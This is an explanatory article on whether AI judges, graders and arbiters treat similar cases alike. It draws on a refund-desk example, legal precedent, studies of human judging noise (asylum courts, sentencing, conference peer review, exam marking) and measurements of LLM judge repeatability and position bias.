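# Consistency Across Cases for AI Judges, Graders and Arbiters

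## What does consistency across cases mean, and where do AI systems judge?

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a case, which can be any single item someone submits, such as an essay, a pair of chatbot answers or a claim for money. Research groups, schools and companies now use AI judges. The people affected want each verdict to be right, and they also want similar cases to get similar verdicts. Common-law courts pursue this consistency by following their own past decisions, but whether AI judges should do the same is an open question.

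In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model to decide refund requests. Its policy is to refund goods that prove faulty within 30 days, but not damage that the customer caused. Amira writes that the lid hinge of her kettle snapped on day ten, as she opened it to fill it. Ben writes that the same thing happened with the same type of kettle, except that his is blue and the hinge snapped on day twelve. The model grants Amira's refund and refuses Ben's.

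Repeat consistency means giving the same verdict when the same case comes back. Someone could test it by resubmitting Amira's request word for word and seeing whether the desk pays again. Cross-case consistency means giving matching verdicts on different cases that are alike in the respects that matter. Comparing Amira's request with Ben's tests this, because colour and two days' extra use do not matter under this policy. A desk can have perfect repeat consistency and still lack cross-case consistency. For example, it might pay Amira every time and refuse Ben every time because her message was longer.

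By contrast, a desk that gives varying verdicts on the same request can treat two such requests alike only by luck. If it approves a request with probability p, independently each time, two identical requests get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when p is one half. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a request of roughly this kind. An Airbnb guest asks for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes, and the policy covers amenities that do not function but excludes minor inconveniences. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. Six runs are too few to establish the approval rate, but if it is near one half, two guests with this complaint would get opposite answers about half the time.

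Consistency is different from correctness. A verdict is correct if it follows from a proper reading of the policy. Suppose the policy does cover snapped hinges. Then the desk was right about Amira and wrong about Ben, and it should pay Ben. If it had refused both claims, it would have been consistent but wrong both times. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, make the same distinction for exams, between reliability (the same result again) and validity (a result that means something). In their example, any two markers will agree on the score of a ten-word spelling test, but the score is a poor measure of how well the pupil writes.

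A close call is a case that the rules do not clearly settle, so a judge may reasonably go either way. When Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of their test requests from the written policy alone, the policy did not directly decide 35 of them. (They had picked the requests for being close, so the share doesn't apply to ordinary ones.) If a snapped hinge is a close call, a judge could defend either paying Amira or refusing Ben, but it is hard to defend doing both. Consistency is therefore a separate requirement, because a judge can reach a defensible verdict in each case and still treat similar cases differently.

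### Bias and noise

Bias is error that leans the same way on average: a stingy desk turns away Amira, Ben and most other people with good claims. Noise is unwanted scatter among verdicts that ought to be the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts both into one equation for a judge that scores answers:

score = true quality + bias + noise

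Averaging several scores of the same answer reduces the noise but not the bias. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of scores.

A judge with a uniform bias, such as one that is equally strict with everyone, still treats like cases alike. In the equation above, however, the bias term depends on the answer, and the examples include biases toward long answers and flattery. Two answers of equal merit but different length then get different scores. Because the same difference appears on every rerun, a test of repeat consistency would not detect it.

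A bias that applies equally to every case can still lead to unequal treatment. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a study with that finding. If a university has the same model grade every essay, and the model adds the same amount to each mark, the students' ranking doesn't change. But if lecturers grade half the essays, the students whose essays happen to go to the model gain an advantage.

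### The vocabulary of precedent

Lawyers have standard terms for the use of past decisions, and these terms fit the refund desk well enough. Suppose the desk decided Amira's request first.

| Term | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | A past decision that counts as a reason to decide later similar cases the same way | Ben points to Amira's refund as a reason to pay him. |
| Stare decisis, within one court | A court follows its own applicable precedent even if it thinks the precedent wrong | The desk pays Ben although it now doubts that Amira should have had her money. |
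| Stare decisis, down a hierarchy | A lower court follows a higher court's precedent and has no power to end it | Head office has ruled for Amira, so every desk pays for snapped hinges. |
| Ratio | The ruling in a case that later courts must follow or distinguish | "A hinge that snaps in ordinary use within 30 days is a fault." |
| Distinguishing | Not following a precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters | Carla had already glued her hinge once, so the desk refuses her and leaves Amira's ruling standing. |
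| Overruling | Declaring a precedent wrong and ending its force | Head office announces that Amira's refund was a mistake and that snapped hinges no longer qualify. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates two reasons to look up Amira's file. Her verdict may be good evidence of what the policy requires, because whoever reached it had the facts and the time to think. The encyclopedia calls this theoretical authority, and it weakens once the desk has grounds to think the verdict was a mistake. Or the verdict may itself settle what the policy means from then on, which is practical authority. Stare decisis depends on practical authority, since it is supposed to hold even where the later court disagrees. Even so, most appeal courts can overrule their own decisions, though they generally need more than disagreement, such as a finding that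 the earlier decision was "plainly" wrong.

It can also be hard to know how broadly a ratio applies. In the encyclopedia's example, a court held a manufacturer liable after someone fell ill from drinking a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. That ruling could cover beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if it is made carelessly. Amira's ruling is similarly unclear. It might cover hinges, moving parts, or anything that breaks in ordinary use, and which of these she chooses determines whether a customer with a snapped handle wins.

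A ruling that distinguishes a precedent must meet two formal constraints. It must keep every factor in the old ratio, and it must still support the old result. Refusing Carla meets both. The new ratio, "snapped in ordinary use within 30 days, after the customer had repaired it", adds a factor to Amira's, and Amira still gets her refund because she repaired nothing. But refusing Ben because his kettle is blue would also meet both constraints, as long as Amira's was a different colour. The formal rules don't determine which differences matter, so an AI judge that has to follow or distinguish its precedents would need some other way to decide.

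### Judging the output of other models

In the first of three roles, AI judges evaluate the output of other AI systems. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic version of such a judge as a function, verdict = J(x, C), where x is the item being evaluated and C is any context supplied with it, such as a scoring guide. The survey lists three uses for the verdicts: comparing models, supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, and filtering machine-written training data.

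This use grew quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four leading conferences. Fewer than 1% used AI judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the AI judge against people.

Inconsistent benchmark scoring harms developers whose models rank too low and anyone who uses the rankings to choose a model. Readers rely on a score from March meaning the same as one from June. There is no ordinary appeal process, but a developer who suspects an unlucky score can usually run the evaluation again.

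The damage from inconsistent judging is harder to see in training. In a common method, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge scores each. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread, so the training signal consists entirely of differences between similar cases. If the answers are equally good, any spread in their scores is judge error, and dividing by it scales that error up to the size of a real signal. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on judges' scores, describes a simple screen for this problem, which compares the spread between answers with the judge's scoring noise on a fixed set of prompts. The report acknowledges that a judge can pass this screen and still be wrong, so experts have to check it separately.

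The choice of judge also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with the same scoring guides under five different judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, against 0.257 before training. An AI judge also marked that test, which makes the comparison a little less clear. But scores also varied on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, from 0.345 to 0.406. The results show that a judge's tendencies carry over into the model it trains, and so affect users who don't know a judge was involved. They show disagreement between judges, not that any one judge is inconsistent.

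### Grading human work

Grading by language models is less common than the spread of AI in schools might suggest. In a survey of 11,500 educators reported in THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026), only 4% cited grading as a use. Those who do grade this way often work without common rules, so two teachers in one school may well be using different models with different instructions. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that 18% of the 2,069 US public-school teachers in Gallup's early-2026 survey had received formal guidance on AI. Nearly 60% had none on using it to grade or give feedback, according to K-12 Dive.

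No More Marking, a British assessment company, runs a more organised scheme in which AI and human judges compare pieces of pupils' writing two at a time. The company combines their choices into a ranking and recommends that teachers still see every piece twice.

Inconsistent marking harms the pupil who gets a lower mark for equal work, and it can harm schools too. Texas has the best recent record of what happens when people can appeal. The state says the engine that scores written answers in its STAAR exams is not generative AI, so it is not an AI judge in the sense used here, but the appeals would work the same way if it were. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, Menchaca (2026) counted 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier. Human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores, roughly one for every five requests.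 People had originally given 42% of those scores, so the machine was not the only source of error. Rescoring also raised the official ratings of 11 school districts, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).

Schools choose which answers to send back, so the one-in-five figure does not measure the overall error rate. Scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a republication of Menchaca's story. The selection also creates a consistency problem, because when an appeal corrects one pupil's mark, an identical answer from a district that did not appeal keeps its original mark. One Texas school-accountability expert attributed the rise in requests to superintendents telling each other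 that the process exists.

### Deciding between parties

An arbiter decides between people who want opposite things, as the refund desk does. AI products for this work are recent, and figures on their use are scarce. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes new AI features for customer-service departments, which Amazon's cloud division announced on 30 November 2026. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI arbitrator that drafts awards in formal disputes.

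Inconsistency harms the party who loses a case that someone in the same position won. It also harms people who aren't in a dispute yet, because they can't plan for how one would end. A shop that knows how disputes over kettle hinges end can price its kettles and train its staff accordingly, and a customer who knows can judge whether a complaint is worth the trouble.

Recourse is patchy. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a chatbot customer to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That would let Ben talk to a person, but it wouldn't entitle him to the refund Amira had. Parties to an arbitration can go to court, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance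 on AI. The complaint there was about how the arbitrator reached the award. A party who suspects that an AI judge treated a similar dispute differently would first have to find out about that dispute.

### Whether past verdicts should bind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person who doubts an old decision normally just reconsiders it, while an institution often treats its past decisions as a constraint, whether or not they were right. An AI judge fits neither description well. It may decide as many cases as an institution does, but in the basic set-up its verdict depends only on x and C, so Amira's case has no bearing on Ben's unless someone puts it into C.

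Some designers already do this with a case store, a searchable record of past cases and verdicts. The system finds the most similar cases and shows them to the judge. Designers still have to decide how much weight the judge should give the old verdicts. If it gives them none, Ben may be denied a refund even though Amira got one. If it must follow them, and Amira's refund was a mistake, the desk will repeat the mistake for every snapped hinge that follows.

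## How inconsistent are human judges and graders?

People often disagree when they judge the same thing, but how much they disagree depends on the task. In England's school exams, a maths candidate's grade hardly depends on who marks the paper. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 3% of applicants from a group of fifteen countries, while a colleague granted it to 75%. These figures matter because the alternative to an AI judge would usually be a person.

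### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variation in judges' decisions into three kinds, which a review at Econlib describes. Suppose a teacher gives two essays 60 and 70. If a colleague gives them 50 and 60, the difference in overall severity is level noise. If another colleague gives them 70 and 60, her average matches the first teacher's but she values different things in an essay, which is pattern noise. If the first teacher rereads the first essay on a Friday evening and gives it 54, that is occasion noise, which is a failure of repeat consistency.

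Level noise is the easiest to fix, because the school can add ten marks to everything the harsh colleague grades. That kind of adjustment doesn't remove pattern noise, which *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* argues is the largest of the three in many systems. An organisation with only one judge has neither kind, because both are differences between judges. That judge's tastes instead act as a fixed bias for or against certain kinds of case.

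### Many judges, one file

The most direct way to measure noise is to give many judges the same file, have each decide alone, and compare their answers. Kahneman and Sibony call this a noise audit. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes one at an investment firm, where all the analysts valued the same company from the same accounts. On average, two valuations were 44% apart. The analysts have to work alone because people who hear their boss's estimate first tend to move towards it, which hides their disagreement without resolving it.

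In the best-known audit in the book *Noise*, the median difference between insurance underwriters pricing identical policies was 55% of the average of their two quotes, as when one quotes $725 and another $1,275. Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* gives 43% for the payouts that claims adjusters set on identical claims. Kahneman and his coauthors also asked 828 executives from various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10%. A *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, also titled *Noise*, describes a financial firm that learned about its noise by accident. A customer mistakenly sent the same application to two of the firm's offices, received very different quotes, and went to a competitor.

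Since the 1970s, researchers have tested judges' consistency by giving them the same cases. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes a 1974 study in which 50 federal judges in New York and neighbouring states received identical pre-sentence reports. In one case, the most lenient judge chose three years in prison, and the most severe chose 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The spread was not due to a few outliers, and the sentences of more experienced judges were no closer to those of their colleagues. In 1977, William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges five hypothetical cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days with a $100 fine to five years.

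Results like these are open to doubt because a busy judge who spends five minutes on a hypothetical burglar, with nobody's liberty at stake, may not be paying attention. Inattention would look just like real disagreement. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, calls the answers "cheap talk". Short descriptions also leave out detail, so judges may imagine different burglars.

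*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) uses Poland's exam for early-career judges as a much better audit. Every candidate received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a sentencing judgment and justify it at length. The result affected their careers, so they had good reason to read the file closely.

Of the 232 candidates, 54% gave the defendant a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% an immediate prison term and 5% a fine, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. At these rates, two candidates picked at random would disagree about the type of punishment roughly 60% of the time. Those who agreed on the type often disagreed on the amount, with fines varying by orders of magnitude and prison terms running from a few months to several years. Uhl and Pickett write that, for an identical theft, some candidates would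 drop the case or set a fine worth six Big Macs, while others would send the thief to prison for four months.

Haste and missing detail can't explain this spread, and neither can differences in experience, because the candidates were all at a similar stage. This makes it stronger evidence than the older surveys. However, these were exam candidates, and in a real court an appeal might moderate the most extreme sentences. A single case also can't separate level noise from pattern noise. A candidate who chose a small fine might be lenient with everyone, or might have felt sorry for this defendant.

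### Judges who draw their cases at random

Real courts don't have the identical cases that an audit needs, but many assign cases to judges at random. If two judges each decide several hundred cases from the same pool, their cases should be about equally strong on average, so a large gap between their grant rates must come mainly from the judges.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to US asylum claims, using 78,459 immigration-court decisions from 2000 to 2004 on applicants from fifteen countries whose nationals often win asylum. The Miami court granted 23% of these claims, but one of its judges granted only about 3% (27 of 958). Colombians there had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 6% to 91%. Across the Los Angeles, Miami and New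 York courts, about a third of the judges had grant rates more than 50% above or below their court's average. For Miami, that means below 11.5% or above 34.5%.

The study's comparisons between cities are weaker evidence. Chinese applicants won 7% of the time in Atlanta and 76% of the time in Orlando, but the applicants in the two cities may have differed. (The researchers knew of no reason why Orlando would attract so many more people with good claims.)

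Later data show similar disparities. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still found large gaps between judges after controlling statistically for other factors. In 14 of 19 courts, the most generous judge was at least four times as likely as the least generous to grant a claim from someone who had applied for asylum on their own initiative. TRAC (2016), a research group that collects government records, reported that the average disparity between judges on the same court had grown by 27% in six years. Its figures for the six years to September 2024 show individual judges' denial rates in San Francisco ranging from 1.3% to 91.6%. That range compares only the two most extreme judges, so it overstates the gap that a typical applicant faces.

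None of this shows which judges are wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that an unusually generous judge may be deciding fairly while stricter colleagues lower the average. They recommended better training and stronger appeals, and did not want quotas. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, covers a response by the immigration-law scholar Stephen Legomsky, who also cautioned against drastic remedies.

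Grant rates can also hide disagreement. Suppose two judges each grant half of their cases but would disagree on every case if they saw the same ones. Each applicant's outcome would then depend entirely on which judge was assigned, even though the judges' grant rates were the same. Comparing grant rates therefore detects level noise but misses most pattern noise.

Henrik Sigstad studied pattern noise using panels, where several judges vote on the same case. If judges differed only in severity, the stricter judges on a split panel would always vote for the tougher outcome. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) reports his results from more than 2,900 cases in five settings, including the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. In up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, the votes did not divide this way. This could happen if, for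 example, a judge is tough on drug offences but easy on white-collar crime.

On average, the judges who voted for the tougher outcome were still the ones who were stricter overall. Sigstad concludes that researchers can keep using random assignment of judges to estimate effects such as what prison does to people's later lives, because the exceptions mostly cancel out. The exceptions still matter to an individual defendant, who can draw a judge with a lenient reputation and get the harshest vote on the panel from that judge.

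### Judging the same item twice

An organisation that handles thousands of items can have a second judge assess some of them without knowing the first judge's verdict. This gives less information about each case than an audit does, because there are only two verdicts per item, but it covers many real cases and decisions.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment. The conference sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees each, without telling the committees. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out, the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 (23.0%).

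The committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them, by the 2p(1 − p) rule for repeated verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore about 0.35. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The results were nearly the same in the 2014 experiment, where the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, although the conference had grown more than fivefold since then.

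The 23% figure slightly understates the inconsistency because it counts as agreement the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those, the committees split on about 27%. However, the senior reviewers noted which of their decisions could have gone the other way, and counting splits on those borderline papers as agreement lowers the rate to 16.0%. Many splits remain where neither committee thought the case was close. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so the answer would have seemed clear to anyone who saw only one committee.

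Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used about 6,000 review scores from 2014 to work out where the disagreement came from. They modelled each score as a sum:

score of paper i by reviewer j = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the part of the paper's score that all reviewers share, bⱼ is the reviewer's general leniency, and εᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency, which is level noise, therefore made up only about 16% of the variance from reviewers. The rest is pattern and occasion noise, which the model can't separate because each reviewer scored a paper only once. NeurIPS organisers have corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers since at least 2005, but about half the variance in the corrected scores still comes from reviewers' particular opinions.

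Since consistent verdicts can still be wrong, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with later citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers. They also argue that if errors are bound to happen, some scatter is useful because varied errors don't shut out the same type of paper every time. A paper that one committee undervalues can do better with another, but not if a single judge decides everything.

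Exam boards in England routinely collect second judgments. Senior examiners mark some answers in advance, and the board mixes these, unidentified, into ordinary examiners' queues, where they typically make up about one answer in twenty. For some long answers, boards also have two examiners mark the same response without seeing each other's marks. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed 16.4 million of these checks from summer 2017. They estimated a candidate's chance of getting the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would produce. It ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one for English language and literature. In every qualification, more than 95% of candidates would get the definitive grade or a grade next to it.

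An essay can deserve more than one mark, but the boards' systems record only one as definitive, so a figure of 0.52 doesn't mean that nearly half of the grades were wrong. Most of the difference between maths and English probably comes from how much room the questions leave for judgment. The figures could also slightly overstate consistency. When Ofqual, the exams regulator, had a group of examiners all mark the same 100 complete scripts, their marks were slightly more spread out than in the routine checks. Even so, these examiners did much better than the asylum judges or the conference reviewers. They work from detailed mark schemes under constant checks, and a candidate's final grade combines many separately marked answers, so some of the errors cancel out.

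### Leaning against the previous decision

Occasion noise is hard to measure directly, because a judge who sees the same file twice may remember it. Researchers instead test whether things that shouldn't matter affect decisions. Ouss and Philippe, for example, found that sentences were three months longer when the verdict came after television coverage of unrelated crimes, though the effect faded quickly.

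A judge's own previous decision can have a similar influence. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2015), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue studied 357 US asylum judges from 1985 to 2013. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. A judge who thinks this way and has just granted asylum will half expect the next claim to be weak, which can tip the decision toward denial when the evidence is unclear.

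Across about 150,000 decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had just granted the previous claim. The effect rose to 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues left out judges with extreme grant rates and compared only same-day cases of the same type. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next claim than after two denials. The average grant rate was 30%. The order of cases doesn't seem to explain this, because the claims that followed a grant were no weaker on the available measures.

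Loan officers and baseball umpires behaved similarly. In an experiment in India, loan officers assessed old loan applications in random order. They were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application just after approving one when their pay didn't depend on accuracy, but the effect nearly vanished when it did. Umpires were 3.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike just after calling one if the pitch was near the edge of the strike zone, but only 0.2 points less likely if the call was obvious. In the 2016 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues say they can't completely rule out another explanation, that a strong case makes the next one look worse by contrast.

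These effects are small compared with the differences between judges, which run to tens of points, but they directly reduce consistency across cases. The asylum judges' tendency to rule the opposite way from their last decision was strongest when the two applicants had the same nationality. Precedent is supposed to lead judges to treat similar cases alike, but this tendency led them to treat such cases differently, presumably without realising it.

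### What sentencing guidelines did

In the 1980s the US Congress tried to reduce differences in sentencing between federal judges by introducing detailed guidelines. Until then a judge could choose almost any sentence within very wide legal limits, a power that the federal judge Marvin Frankel called "terrifying and intolerable". The guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, use a grid of 258 boxes. The seriousness of the offence determines the row, and the offender's criminal record determines the column. Each box gives a range of sentences, with the maximum about 25% above the minimum. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

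The differences between judges shrank only a little under the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues estimated that two typical judges in the same courthouse differed in average sentence length by 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap fell less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had become longer. These estimates cover only the sentences that judges announced. They don't account for differences between prosecutors or for parole, which, before the guidelines, affected how long people spent in prison.

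In 2005 the Supreme Court held that mandatory sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. The guidelines stayed the same, but judges no longer had to follow them. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, compared judges who received cases at random. Before the ruling, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average got an extra 2.6 months. After further rulings in 2007 weakened review by appeal courts, the figure was 5.3 months. The final version, published in 2014 and covering almost 400,000 defendants, also reports that the differences between judges doubled.

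This suggests that much of the guidelines' effect depended on their being binding. Habit seems to have mattered too, because judges appointed after the 2005 ruling followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. Some of the differences also came from prosecutors. Yang found that they seemed to decide when to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences partly based on which judge had the case, and a rule that binds only judges doesn't constrain those decisions.

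Most judges liked the change. In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges that Yang cites, 75% said that the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges may simply enjoy having discretion, but they also had the argument that uniform sentences can treat unlike cases alike. A binding grid gives two offenders the same range even if they differ in a morally important way that the grid doesn't account for.

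Anderson and colleagues accept that the guidelines may have produced "unwarranted uniformity", but their measure can't detect it because they define disparity as variation that comes from who decides the case. By that definition, a law that sentenced every offender to five years would produce no disparity. Their article also describes how one official, Stephen Trott, changed his mind. In 1987, while at the Department of Justice, he urged the commission writing the guidelines to leave judges very little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and wrote to the commission's new chairman that "the cure is worse than the disease".

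## Does an AI judge give the same verdict when the same case comes back?

An AI judge usually gives the same verdict when a clear case comes back. On close calls, the verdict can change when someone runs the judge again, swaps the order of the answers, rewords the question or replaces the model. The verdict should stay the same, because none of these changes affects the case. At the refund desk, for example, Amira might send the same request twice, or the shop's reply might come before her complaint in the prompt. The question might be whether to refuse her instead of whether to pay her, or a software supplier might upgrade the model overnight.

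### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two sets of verdicts match gives too rosy a picture, because two judges who toss coins still match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose they agree on 85% of refund requests and each approves half. By chance they would both approve a quarter of the requests and both refuse a quarter, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70. If each approved 90% of requests, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

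In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They warn that raw agreement makes AI judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, they equate 85% agreement with human labels to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48.

Correcting for chance agreement isn't enough to explain a gap that big. People could call an MT-Bench comparison a tie, so there are three labels, and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would mean the judge agreed with people only about 65% of the time.

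The low MT-Bench kappas probably come largely from how AI judges handle ties. The 85% agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them. If 23% of the human labels were ties and the judge missed them all, its overall agreement would drop from 85% to 65%, which is close to what the kappa implies. Results on RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of the labels there. The formula predicts a kappa of 0.89 for that level of agreement, and the paper reports 0.88.

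### Running the judge again

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

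In practice the output still varies, and the likely reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Companies run their models on many servers, and the order of additions can vary with the hardware and with how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token, so a judge that reasons before it decides can reach the opposite verdict.

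Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest these causes for the variation they found at temperature 0, though outsiders can't inspect the companies' systems to confirm them. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented, so there was a serious argument for each side. A model summarised each case, changing the names and giving the best arguments for both parties. They then asked three leading models of the time 20 times per question which party should win.

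When asked the same legal questions repeatedly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently on different runs. The cases were close, and the original judges had also split on them.

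The percentages overstate the risk to any one litigant, because a question counts as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differs. At that rate, two people with identical cases would get different verdicts 9.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions that were only slightly unstable.

Those models are now old, and newer ones repeat their verdicts more reliably, at least on easier material. Norman and colleagues reran 17 judges three to five times at temperature 0 and measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can compare more than two sets of verdicts. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set that includes maths and coding problems. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the same outcomes on every run of a simulated accident case. However, that case had a legally correct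 answer, so we can't infer from it how they would handle the split appeals.

Grading essays leaves more room for judgment. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three models score the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam three more times at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent, with an alpha of 0.998, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for the same answer averaged about 0.4 points out of ten, but it was 1.16 for one answer, which could decide whether a borderline candidate passes.

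One obvious way to handle this variation is to run the judge several times and take a vote. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many runs that takes. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for that pair. But about three in ten pairs got the same verdict on all 50 runs, while a similar share had more than 20% of runs against the majority. When 20% of runs go against the majority, any two runs disagree 32% of the time.

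A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A vote of three runs raised that to about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. For the less stable half of the tasks, reaching even 90% took 15 runs. Close calls need more runs because a vote is less likely to pick the judge's favoured answer when the judge is nearly split. By the binomial formula, a vote of 11 almost always picks an answer that the judge favours on 90% of runs, but only about 75% of the time if the judge favours it on 60% of runs.

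The figure of 11 is a rough guide because it comes from 29 tasks and two models from one company. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, so the judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary comparisons. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so some of the apparent noise may be position bias. At temperature 0, the share of runs that disagreed with the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the company's servers, but answer order could also have contributed if it still varied.

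Scores on a scale also vary. In the same study, a single score out of ten had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the average gap between the two competing answers was less than 0.4. The difference between a 9 and an 8 could easily be noise.

### Swapping the order of the answers

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. If order had no effect, the answer shown first would win half the time, so they scored each judge by how far that answer's win rate was from one half. The scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba.

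Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeat reliability of any judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Rerunning a judge doesn't reveal a bias toward the first answer or toward long answers.

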